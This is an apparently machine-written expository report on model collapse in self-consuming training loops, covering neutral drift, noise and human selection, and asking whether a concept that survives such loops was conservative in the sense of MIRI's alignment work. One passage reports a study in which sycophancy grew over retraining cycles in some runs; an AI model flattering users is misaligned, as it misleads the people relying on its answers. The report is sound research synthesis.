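# What recursive training on model outputs reveals about concept drift toward edge cases

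## What are a conservative concept, an edge case and a self-consuming loop?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and then produces new ones of the same kind. Text and images from such models are now common on the web, so the next model's training data will include some of the last one's output. Researchers study an extreme version of this by training a model, training a second model on the first one's outputs, and continuing for several rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) called this an autophagous, or self-consuming, loop. Its best-known effect is model collapse, in which the models lose rare cases and later most variety.

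AI safety researchers have an older, separate worry about how far a machine will stretch a category beyond the examples it learned from. A conservative concept stretches very little. It has a simple boundary that fits the examples and admits as few other things as possible. "Concept" here means what a learner takes a category to be, which shows in both what it accepts and what it generates as members. The question connecting the two subjects is whether a concept that comes through a self-consuming loop intact must have been conservative to begin with.

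### Simple, narrow and conservative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of someone who has a rule in mind and is asked whether each of seven numbers fits it. They answer that 3, 5, 13 and 19 do, while 4, 14 and 28 do not.

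"All odd numbers" fits all seven answers and is about as short as a rule can be, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power 999, which have little in common with 3 and 19 apart from being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly longer and reduces the members from infinitely many to nine. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more complicated but also excludes 9 and 15, leaving seven members. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as the data allow, but it is a list, and a learner using it could never recognise a fifth member. Yudkowsky counts the odd-number range as both simple and conservative, and the primes as a little less simple and more conservative. The example doesn't specify how much simplicity to give up for a more conservative rule.

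Suppose a powerful AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, and its designers have shown it five good burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the ten may well accept a burrito full of botulinum toxin, because none of the five non-burritos contained any. The designers can add a poisoned burrito to the negative examples, but then they have to think of ricin, then radioactive iodine, and so on. A conservative concept would spare them some of this work. None of the five good burritos was poisonous, so a rule that fits them narrowly should exclude even poisons nobody thought of. The rule still has to accept a sixth good burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five. It also has to apply to burritos rather than pictures of burritos, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

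Is this just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives? A reader of the Arbital page asked that, and another proposed a formula for it:

loss = 100(1 − λ) · FP + (1 − λ) · FN + λ · R

FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, R is a penalty for complexity, and λ sets how much complexity matters. The formula weights a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. But it fails on the example it ought to capture. All four number rules make no mistakes on the seven queries, so FP and FN are zero, the choice depends only on the complexity penalty, and the formula selects "all odd numbers". A reply on the page identifies the same problem, saying that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers do not know about, and that penalizing known errors cannot prevent errors that never appear in the data.

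*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists conservative concepts as one of eight research problems and restates the idea for machine learning. In its example, a system has detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and its makers want it to produce a fairly average screwdriver. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper to produce. The smallest possible concept includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers already scanned. The system cannot copy any of these as precisely as they were scanned, so it could make nothing.

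The paper mostly adds a list of obvious methods and the reasons they fall short. One can train a classifier and then search for the object it labels "screwdriver" with the greatest confidence, but the search turns up strange objects that the negative examples never covered. One can train a generator against a critic that distinguishes its products from real screwdrivers, but the critic may detect differences far finer than the generator can control, such as the exact shade of the paint. Taylor and colleagues left open what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, and even whether such concepts form a natural kind. *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems*, MIRI's announcement of the paper, gives a more everyday example, in which a cooking robot with an understocked fridge should assume that the cat is not food. Nobody had a clear way to formalise this either, according to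 the announcement.

Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, doubted that the problem needed separate work. He argued that if the designers have a process that can judge burritos, a learner rewarded according to its verdicts will find the concept "definitely a burrito" by itself, because staying inside that concept earns reward. Yudkowsky asked whether there could be a judge that nobody could tamper with and that would catch poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito-maker. They disagreed about the quality of outside judgement, but a self-consuming loop in its simplest form has none.

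### Boundaries, distributions and bags

A machine can represent a concept in two ways. A classifier labels each object yes or no, so its concept is a set with a boundary, containing every object labeled yes. A generator produces some objects often and others rarely, so its concept is a probability distribution. The two can differ. For example, a classifier may give the same yes to an ordinary handbag and to a smudge that happens to resemble one, while a generator produces a thousand handbags for every smudge.

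Yudkowsky's definition concerns boundaries, whereas the usual self-consuming loop retrains a generator and so changes a distribution. A classifier outside the loop does not change unless someone retrains it too.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, used a fixed boundary to track a changing distribution. They trained image generators on a mixture of T-shirts, the common class, and bags, the rare class, from Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small clothing images. They defined the bag region as every image labeled as a bag by a classifier that never changed during the experiment. The core of that region contains the images whose log-odds of being a bag, a measure of the classifier's confidence, are at least as high as those of the median real bag that the classifier gets right.

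The core therefore holds about half of all real bags, the more typical ones. The rest of the bag region is the periphery, which holds untypical images that still count as bags. An edge case, such as a T-shirt so distorted that the classifier only just labels it a "bag", lies far out in the periphery or at the boundary. When bags make up 20% of the real images, the core accounts for just under 10% of all images and the periphery for about the same share.

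But confidence is only a proxy for typicality. A classifier accepts the strange screwdrivers that worried Taylor and colleagues with very high confidence, and the log-odds rule would put similarly strange bags in the core. For their experiments with points on a plane, Zhang and colleagues defined the core more safely, as an ellipse around the place where the rare group is densest. A point far outside the ellipse is not in the core, however clearly it lies on the rare side of the boundary.

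### One generation of a loop

The same experiment gives a concrete picture of the loop. In one of its settings a generation runs as follows.

1. Take the current generator. The first one in the chain learned from 128 real images, without any labels to say which were bags.
2. Draw 56 images from it. In some runs the experimenters added random noise to the compressed codes from which the generator decodes its images.
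3. Put these together with 72 fresh real images, to make a new training set of 128.
4. Fit a new generator to that set.
5. Sample from the new generator and use the fixed classifier to measure what share of its images falls in the bag region and what share in the core.

The new generator then replaces the old one. Zhang and colleagues ran six such rounds and repeated the whole chain hundreds of times, because with so few images, chains differ a good deal by chance.

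With large language models, experimenters must also choose where each new model starts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) mostly restarted from the same initial model in every cycle, so only the synthetic text passed from one generation to the next. In other runs they continued training the previous cycle's model, so a change in the concept could pass through either the data or the weights.

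The training set can be assembled in three main ways. Suppose the first model trains on 100 real examples and each model produces 100 outputs. In a replace-only loop, the sixth model trains only on the fifth model's 100 outputs. In a loop with fresh real data, it might train on 70 of those outputs and 30 new real examples. In an accumulating loop, it trains on the 100 original real examples and all 500 outputs from the five earlier models, so the real examples stay in the set but make up only a sixth of it. Rice University's *Breaking MAD*, an account of the work by Alemohammad and colleagues, describes a variant that keeps adding the same fixed set of real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also lists a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a subsample to limit computation.

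Whether each round discards the earlier data greatly affects the result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that many prominent papers assume developers delete all their data after every round, which leading laboratories don't do. This seems right as a criticism of forecasts about future models. It has less force against experiments on what a learner does to a concept when nothing corrects it, which have good reason to leave out correcting data. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) uses the fully synthetic loop, which it treats as the most extreme case, to see the largest changes from one generation to the next.

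### Shrinking, moving and thinning

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. For a single concept, it is more useful to ask what happened to its shape, and there are three outcomes to distinguish.

The concept can shrink, so that the generator produces fewer and fewer kinds of member, or move, so that the typical member changes. Both can happen in one loop. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the simplest case, in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The curve's width shrinks toward zero while its centre wanders away from the true mean. The average squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit because of the wandering centre rather than the shrinking width.

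The remaining outcome is harder to notice. The core of a concept can shrink while its periphery grows, so counting the concept's members doesn't reveal the change. This happened to the bags. After six rounds with added noise, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the generated images as bags, as it should have, but the core had fallen to 57% of its proper share. The core went from just under 10% of all images to a little under 6%, so the periphery must have risen from about 10% to more than 14%. Without the noise, the core kept 82% of its share.

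"Concept drift" is a convenient name for all three, but it already has another meaning in machine learning. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y). Some papers, such as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), reserve the term for a change in P(y | X), the relation between input and label that a model has to predict. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a reader whose interests change while the supply of news articles stays the same. In this usual sense, the world changes and the model becomes outdated. Here, bags and T-shirts stay the same, and the learned concept changes because each model is trained on its predecessor's output.

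### If a concept survives, was it conservative?

A developer who can't directly inspect the boundary of a model's learned concept could run the model through a loop, training each new model on the previous one's outputs, and see whether the concept changes. This is plausibly informative because a loose concept will occasionally generate a strange member. The next model receives that member as an ordinary example, fits a concept that covers it, and may extend the concept to even stranger ones. A tight concept produces far fewer examples that could mislead the next model. For example, a learner with the rule "odd numbers between 3 and 19" might generate 7 or 11, and neither gives the next learner any reason to look beyond 19.

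With some learners, a concept can survive a self-consuming loop without being conservative. Suppose a learner always prefers the shortest rule. From 3, 5, 13 and 19 it infers "all odd numbers", and generates some odd numbers. Its successor infers the same rule from these, and so does every learner after it. The concept is stable, but Yudkowsky gave it as his example of a concept that is not conservative. The question is therefore which learners and loops, if any, make survival evidence that a concept is conservative.

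Nobody appears to have proposed such a test in print as of December 2026, though several groups have used recursion to study other things. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as input and find that images from the training set stay close to the original, while unfamiliar ones drift away. They use this to test whether a given image was in the training data. They never retrain the model, so this is frozen-model recursion, not a self-consuming loop. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) passes data along a chain of learners to reveal a language model's priors, the assumptions it starts with before it is given any evidence. Roe and colleagues do retrain, but they test whether traits such as sycophancy grow stronger over the cycles. In their experiments with synthetic documents, this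 happened in 12 of 270 runs.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) connects the self-consuming loop to iterated learning, the study of what happens to a language or skill when each learner picks it up from the one before. It does not discuss conservative concepts. This report's question therefore joins two literatures that developed separately. Combining them takes some work because Yudkowsky's definition ignores how often a member of the concept occurs, and researchers can run a collapse experiment without drawing a boundary around any concept.

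## Why does a concept shrink when a model learns from its own outputs?

Each model in a self-consuming loop learns its concept from a limited sample, which usually leaves some members out. If a kind of member never appears in a model's training data, the model can't learn about it and won't produce it for its successor. This is enough to shrink a concept even if every model reproduces its training data faithfully. Real models also make mistakes, and the early experiments didn't separate the effects of those mistakes from those of limited sampling.

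### Three sources of error

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) identify three causes of collapse, which are finite samples, limited expressivity and imperfect fitting, and consider finite samples the main one. Each generation loses whatever its sample misses, and this loss would disappear only if the sample were infinite.

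Limited expressivity is a mismatch between the data and the shapes a model can represent. Suppose a concept covers two separate groups, handbags and rucksacks, and the model can only draw a single bell curve. It will put the peak somewhere between the groups, where there may be no bags. With endless samples and perfect fitting, this error occurs only once, because each later model can fit the previous bell curve exactly. The concept then stays stable, but it is a bad one because it includes many things halfway between a handbag and a rucksack.

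Imperfect fitting would remain even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. It comes from the training procedure, for instance quirks of the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. Successive models usually share a procedure, so the same errors can recur and grow. For example, a model may assign high probability to a region where its training set had no examples, and the next model then trains on samples from that region as ordinary data.

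Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. They use late collapse for the later stage, in which the output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, had it continue every 64-token block of the original dataset by another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on these continuations. They ran the whole chain of generations five times. They measured the damage by perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

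OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. Later models trained only on generated text still learned something about the task, but Shumailov and colleagues reported that their performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points. Performance worsened only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data.

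Later models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, so in that sense the text became more typical. But they also produced a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have generated. In one chain, the first model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about Revival architecture, while the ninth generation responded with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity.

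This experiment does not isolate the effect of finite sampling. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability. This favours typical text, so each generation involved selection as well as chance. The prompts also introduced real text.

Alemohammad and colleagues trained their image models from scratch in every generation. One chain began with 70,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and another with 60,000 handwritten digits. Both chains were replace-only loops with the same number of images in every generation. The researchers tracked precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie within the range of the generated ones. Precision and recall both fell steadily when the researchers sampled without favouring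 image quality. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When sampling favoured quality, precision stayed high but recall fell faster.

Alemohammad and colleagues also ran a loop on artificial data, a mixture of 25 separate clusters of points. Over 2,000 generations, the fitted mixture gradually lost clusters. The overall variance of the points did not reflect the lost clusters well, so they preferred recall as a measure of diversity. Variance has the same problem in the next example, which is simple enough to calculate.

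### Drawing a hundred bags

Suppose a generator produces ordinary handbags 60% of the time and 40 unusual kinds of bag 1% of the time each. Each new generator copies its shares from a sample of 100 bags drawn from the previous one. If the sample contains 57 handbags, the new generator makes handbags 57% of the time. Because each generator matches its sample exactly and nobody picks out the nicer bags, the shares change only through chance in sampling, which is called neutral drift. Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to describe how gene variants spread or die out by chance.

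All 100 draws miss a given odd kind with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. So on average about 15 of the 40 odd kinds vanish in the first generation, and later generations can't recover them without data from outside the loop.

| Average over many chains | Odd kinds left | Their combined share | Chance that two random bags differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40% | 0.636 |
| After 1 generation | 25 | 40% | 0.630 |
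| After 10 generations | about 6 | 40% | 0.575 |

The last column is a common measure of diversity, and it hardly changes while most of the edge cases disappear. Their combined share doesn't change, because a kind that makes up 1% of the output will on average make up 1% of the next sample. The few edge cases that survive ten generations therefore grow from 1% of the output to about 6% each.

The survival figures come from a formula in Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. A kind with c copies in the original sample survives k generations with a probability of at least

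1 − exp(−c · gₖ), where gₖ lies between 1/k and 3/k.

The bound is close for rare kinds. After ten generations, g is about 0.17, so a kind that starts with one copy has a 16% chance of surviving, compared with 58% for five copies and 97% for twenty. The time a model takes to forget a kind is roughly proportional to how often that kind occurred at the start.

Diversity falls more slowly, by a factor that is easy to derive. Pick two bags at random from the new sample of N, allowing the same bag to come up twice. With probability 1/N it does come up twice, and then the two picks are certainly of the same kind. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old generator, and they differ as often as its bags always did. Writing H for the chance that two bags differ, this gives

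expected new H = (1 − 1/N) × old H.

With N = 100, expected diversity halves about every 69 generations. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues prove the same formula for a simple language model that learns which word follows a fixed context.

Eventually only one kind is left, and chance determines which. Suppose an edge case starts with a share of 5%. Its expected share stays at 5% in every later generation, but its actual share must end at either 0 or 100%. For these outcomes to average 5%, the edge case must take over in 5% of chains.

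The odd bags start with a combined share of 40%, so 40% of chains end with a generator that makes only one odd kind of bag, even though each of the 40 odd kinds is unlikely to be the one that survives. The survivor is therefore usually typical only if most of the concept's output was typical to begin with. If the core makes up only half of the output, as it did for the real bags in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, pure drift would leave an untypical survivor half the time.

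An edge case also takes a long time to take over. With two variants at 95% and 5% and 100 draws per generation, the bounds of Seddik and colleagues put the average wait until only one is left between 20 and about 940 generations. Their simulations suggest that the true average grows in proportion to the number of draws, and the standard approximation in population genetics gives about 40 generations. That average combines chains that lose the 5% variant, which take about 30 generations, with chains in which it takes over, which take almost 200. At this sample size, an experiment of six or ten generations would show many losses and almost no completed takeovers.

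The relevant N is the number of examples of the concept, which can be tiny even in a huge collection of text. Seddik and colleagues make this point about contexts. When there are very many contexts, each has few samples, and the predictions for any one of them collapse quickly.

At the other extreme, drift stops if the samples are infinitely large. Every set of shares is then a fixed point, which retraining leaves unchanged, so a concept that includes many odd bags is as stable as one that includes few. Riis describes all the fixed points for models that predict each word from the few words before it, and these models also have infinitely many.

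### A test on real text

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how much of the collapse in trained models this simple process explains. The study used Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick* to train trigram models, which choose each word based on the previous two. Each later generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks written by the one before it. After 12 generations, only 20% of the rare words remained for Darwin and 18% for Melville. Le then replaced the models with blind draws from the word counts, without fitting anything to the results. The draws also predicted 20% and 18% for the final generation, and their predictions were within 3 percentage points at every generation, even in runs that included some fresh human text.

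A neural network that wrote letter by letter did much worse, keeping only 4% of its rare words after six generations. Most of the loss came early, because the network misspelled most rare words the first time it copied them. These misspellings came from imperfect fitting, which added to the loss from drift.

Le also repeated the OPT-125m experiment without beam search or human prompts, sampling each word according to the model's own probabilities. Perplexity on human text still rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations. The models therefore deteriorate even when the sampling method doesn't favour probable text, which answers the main objection to the original design. But drift no longer accurately predicted how many rare words would survive. The first copy kept 75% of them, compared with the 78% expected from drift, and the tenth generation still had 59%, compared with an expected 33%.

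Le's explanation is that every generation started again from the same pretrained weights, which already contain many rare words and can resupply those that have dropped out of the synthetic text. This seems the most likely explanation. If so, a rare member of a concept can survive in such a loop even when it is missing from the previous generation's outputs, because the learner keeps reintroducing it.

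### A bell curve that narrows and wanders

Many features of a concept vary continuously, such as the size of a bag. Suppose the original sizes follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Each generation draws n sizes from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. The new mean is the sample's average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from that mean.

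The argument about pairs of bags works here too. The variance of a sample is half the average squared difference between two random picks from it. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same bag and the difference is zero. So the variance falls on average by the factor (1 − 1/n) per generation, and after t generations

expected variance = σ₀² (1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. Each new mean misses the old one by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. These steps have no preferred direction, so their expected squares simply add up:

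expected squared distance from μ₀ = σ₀² [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ].

The curve's expected variance and its expected squared distance from where it started always sum to the original variance, σ₀², so on average the curve moves farther away as it narrows. With n = 100, after 100 generations the expected variance is 37% of σ₀² and the expected squared distance is 63%. In the end, the curve has zero width and the expected squared distance equals σ₀².

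The loop eventually leaves each chain producing bags of a single size, but that size varies between chains about as much as it varied among the original bags.

For large n, the points where chains settle follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance σ₀². About 77% of chains stop within one original standard deviation of the starting mean, about 5% stop more than two away, and about 1.3% stop more than three away, compared with 0.3% of single draws from the original curve. So most chains settle on a fairly typical size, but extreme edge cases turn up about five times as often as in the original data.

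The factor (1 − 1/n) does not depend on σ₀², so a wide concept and a narrow one with the same number of examples lose the same fraction of their variance in each generation. Under neutral drift, the relative rate of shrinkage depends on the number of examples and not the width of the concept, which makes the loop a poor test of conservatism. For example, a wide concept with 10,000 examples per generation will lose a smaller fraction of its variance each time than a narrow one with 100.

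The maximum-likelihood fit slightly underestimates variance, but the shrinkage also occurs without this bias. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, and the expected variance then stays at σ₀² forever. Alemohammad and colleagues and Shumailov and colleagues both used this corrected version and proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. A few chains with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others collapse. With the correction, the expected squared distance of the mean no longer levels off but grows by σ₀²/n in every generation.

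### How fast it happens

Shumailov and colleagues proved that these simple loops must collapse eventually, but under pure drift this often takes a very long time. Suresh and colleagues showed that the width of the bell curve shrinks on a timescale of about n generations, where n is the number of examples used to fit each model. For n = 100, their bound guarantees a 95% probability that the standard deviation will be below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 generations. The bound is loose, and a typical chain with maximum-likelihood fits gets there in about 230. With a million examples, by either estimate, this would take more generations than any real sequence of models could reach.

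If drift worked on faces as it does on a single bell curve, training on 70,000 images per generation would delay any noticeable narrowing for thousands of generations, but the face models visibly deteriorated within five. The comparison is rough, because a face model has to learn far more than a mean and a variance. Still, finite sampling is probably not the main cause of the cross-hatching. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes it, which would mean that each model adds the flaw again.

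The rate also depends on how the loop handles its data. Under maximum-likelihood drift, each generation loses a fixed fraction, 1/n, of the remaining variance. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* analyses a process in which generation t is expected to lose at least a fraction ψ/t of the remaining variance, where ψ is between 0 and 1. The variance then falls at least as fast as t to the power −ψ. If ψ = 1 and the loss equals this minimum, the variance halves each time the number of generations doubles, so each halving takes longer than the last.

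A developer can slow drift without any outside data by drawing a larger sample in each generation, though this would preserve a bad concept just as well as a good one. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that the sample must grow faster than linearly with the generation number to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the fitting method is substantially biased. When only the mean of a bell curve has to be learned, doubling the sample in every generation limits the expected squared error to twice that of the first fit, no matter how many generations follow.

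### Averages and single chains

Schaeffer and colleagues found conflicts among definitions of collapse, including one within the 2023 version of the paper by Shumailov and colleagues. That version defines early and late collapse, then proves that an average error grows without limit, which matches neither definition. The criticism is fair for the average error, but the theorem published in 2024 also states that the variance goes to zero, which is late collapse as the paper defines it.

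*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsing if its error, divided by the error of a model with the same amount of real data, grows without limit over the generations. The wandering mean meets this definition because its expected squared error after t generations is about t times that of a fresh fit, as long as t is much smaller than n. But the ratio would grow in the same way if the curve moved without narrowing, so it doesn't show whether a concept has shrunk or only shifted.

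Xu and colleagues also object to average errors because a developer runs only one or a few sequences of models, and the average over infinitely many sequences may describe none of them. In their example, the mean is known and each generation estimates only the variance. With 100 samples per generation, the average squared error of that estimate after 100 generations is more than six times the square of the true variance, and it keeps growing. Yet the probability that any one sequence has a variance close to zero approaches 1, so someone who saw only the average error might wrongly think that the concept was expanding rapidly.

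In the milder, maximum-likelihood case, the average can also overstate how much variance a typical chain keeps. After 100 generations with n = 100, the mean variance across chains is 37% of the original, but the median is only about 13%.

The problem is worse with discrete kinds. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 chains that all began with a variant at 20% and drew 100 samples per generation. Every chain ended at either 0 or 100%, but the variant's expected share stays at 20% in every generation. If researchers pooled the outputs of a thousand such chains, they would find close to the original proportions and might conclude that the concept had not changed, even though none of the models had kept both variants.

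Each chain must therefore be examined separately to see what it has kept. Zhang and colleagues do this by calculating the probability that a single chain ends with less than half of the core's proper share. Because their training sets are small, they use exact counts, which reduced the average error of their forecasts from 1.85 to 0.49 percentage points in a benchmark of 2,178 settings.

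## When does the drift run toward edge cases?

Chance alone does not favor edge cases. Recursive training moves a concept toward edge cases more reliably when the outputs change before the next model trains on them. The outputs may pick up noise, or someone may select which ones to use.

### Noise between generations

In Zhang and colleagues' bag experiment, adding noise reduced the core to 57.4% of its proper share, compared with 81.9% without noise, while the bag region still made up more than a fifth of the output. They added noise only to the 56 images that each generator passed on, not to the 72 fresh real ones. Before decoding each image, they randomly shifted each of the eight numbers in its compressed code, typically by about three quarters of that number's usual spread.

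The experimenters ran the classifier on the same 56 images with and without the noise. On average, the noise raised the share of bags among them from 21.8% to 24.0%, a gain of 2.26 percentage points per round. It lowered the share in the core from 6.5% to 2.8%, a loss of 3.74 points.

Both figures are net flows, the share of images that enter a region minus the share that leave it. T-shirts outnumber bags four to one, so more images enter the bag region than leave it, even if both are equally likely to cross the boundary. If 3% of each crossed, the bag region would gain 2.4% of all images and lose 0.6%. More images leave the core than enter it because typical bags are crowded together there, so a random nudge is much more likely to push an image out than to bring one in. In each round, between 67% and 76% of the core's images left it.

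Zhang and colleagues show that when noise is added directly to points in space, their density follows the heat equation, so points spread from crowded places to sparse ones. At the edge of the bag region, density falls with distance from the large cluster of T-shirts, so the flow runs inward. At the edge of the core, density falls with distance from the center of the bags' own cluster, so the flow runs outward.

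The fresh images limit both effects. Suppose each generator exactly copied the proportions in its training set, and 20% of real images fell in the bag region. The bag share would then settle about 1.8 points (2.26 × 56/72) above 20%, at 21.8%, which matches the average the generators produced. The same calculation for the core, with noise removing 57% of its fed-back share each round, gives 69% of the proper share. The measured figure is lower, at 57%, so the generators probably blur the core as well. The core's average share also fell in the chains without noise, which supports this explanation because neutral drift alone would not have lowered it.

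Zhang and colleagues also counted the chains that ended with less than half of the core's proper share.

| Fresh real images out of 128 | Noise | Chains that lost over half the core |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42% |
| 72 | No | 9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35% |
| 112 | Yes | 8% |

With 72 fresh images, noise made this outcome about four times as common. The study covers only one pair of clothing classes and one noise level, so the effects may differ in size for other concepts. The flows should still run in the same direction wherever a small class with a dense centre borders a much larger one.

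More noise sometimes thins the core less. In the experiments with points on a plane, where the rare group made up 5% of the data and 40 of the 128 points were fresh, 44% of chains lost over half the core when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.675, but 26% did at 0.9. The most likely reason is that the stronger noise threw enough points from the large group into the small group's core to replace those that left. A core can therefore look well populated when many of its points came from another group. The distribution of the noise also matters. When the experimenters disturbed only a quarter of the points, but twice as far, the share of chains that lost over half the core rose from 26% to 52%, even though the total variance of the noise was the same.

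A model's own errors can also push a concept outward. Zhang and colleagues gave the same noise to ten kinds of model. After six rounds, outliers made up 12.5% to 24.4% of the points on the rare side for nine of the models, and 47.4% for the tenth. The tenth used standard DDIM, a method that turns random noise into data through a fixed series of steps, and its errors built up from round to round. Cutting the series short reduced its outliers to 12.5%.

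### When noise hides drift

The bell curve from the neutral-drift calculation shows how noise and chance interact. Suppose each generation draws n values, adds independent noise with variance s² to each, and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood. Noise adds s² to the variance, and finite sampling then removes a fraction 1/n of the total:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n)(old variance + s²).

The two effects balance when the variance equals (n − 1)s². With 100 values per generation and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, they balance at a variance of 0.99. If the original variance is 1, the expected width hardly changes, although every generation blurs the concept and loses part of it. The centre also keeps wandering. So an unchanged width does not mean that a model has copied its predecessor faithfully.

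Larger samples upset this balance. With 10,000 values per generation and the same noise, the variance would eventually approach 100. Drawing more samples effectively reduces drift but not noise, so the concept spreads further in the long run.

### Selection moves the centre

Now suppose that there is no noise and that the samples are very large, but people prefer bigger bags. Each bag's chance of reaching the next training set is proportional to exp(bx), where x is its size and b measures the strength of the preference. If the current sizes follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the selected sizes follow the product of the curve and the weight. Completing the square gives

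exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) · exp(bx) ∝ exp(−(x − μ − bσ²)²/2σ²).

This is another bell curve, with

new mean = μ + bσ² and new variance = σ².

So the concept's mean moves by b times its variance in each generation, while its variance stays the same. With b = 0.5 and a variance of 1, a bag one standard deviation larger than another gets 1.65 times the weight. This preference is fairly mild, but after six generations the typical bag is three standard deviations above the original mean, larger than all but 0.13% of the original bags. Because the variance hasn't changed, measuring diversity would not reveal the drift.

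The calculation relies on a learner that generalises. When the learner fits a bell curve to a sample of large bags, the curve's upper tail includes bags larger than any in the sample, so the next generator can produce them. A learner that could only repeat sizes it had seen would never get past the largest bag in its first sample, which for 100 bags averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A conservative concept also needs the ability to generalise in order to recognise a sixth good burrito.

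Other preferences change the width. If people favour bags close to an ideal size u, with weight exp(−c(x − u)²/2), then 1/σ² grows by c each generation. With c = 0.5 and an initial variance of 1, six generations reduce the variance to a quarter and move the mean three quarters of the way to u. If people favour bags at either extreme, with weight exp(cx²/2), then 1/σ² falls by c each generation and the concept spreads out. In general, a bell curve shifts if the logarithm of the weight is a straight line, narrows if the logarithm curves downward and widens if the logarithm curves upward.

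Under neutral drift, a concept's width does not affect the fraction of variance it loses. But selection shifts wide concepts more relative to their width, while noise of a fixed size widens narrow ones more. For example, take a wide concept with a standard deviation of 1 and a narrow one with 0.2. Six generations of selection with b = 0.5 move the wide concept by three of its own standard deviations and the narrow one by only 0.6. Six generations of noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 make the wide concept 24% wider and the narrow one almost four times as wide. So surviving selection is some evidence that a concept is narrow, but a narrow concept is more likely to fail a test with noise of a fixed size.

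### Loops in which people choose

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of selection. Its motivating example is Midjourney, an image service that offers four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and a later model may train on them.

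In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where the reward r measures how much people like the output. When K is very large, the picks follow the old distribution weighted by exp(r), which is the bag calculation with r = bx. Selection is weaker with fewer options. With two bags and b = 0.5, the mean moves by about 0.22 in the first generation instead of 0.5, and the variance falls by about 5%. After six generations, the typical bag is about 1.2 standard deviations out rather than three.

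Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the reward has an upper limit r*, the average of exp(r) rises in every generation by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*).

The reward stops rising only when all outputs have the same reward. If some of the original outputs had the highest possible reward, the loop converges to exactly those outputs, in their original proportions, so variety survives only among equally popular outputs. For very large K, t rounds of this process are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training a model to produce what people prefer, with a penalty for departing from the original model. That penalty shrinks as 1/t. The people choosing the data are therefore in effect training the model to please them, even though each model in the loop only imitates its training data.

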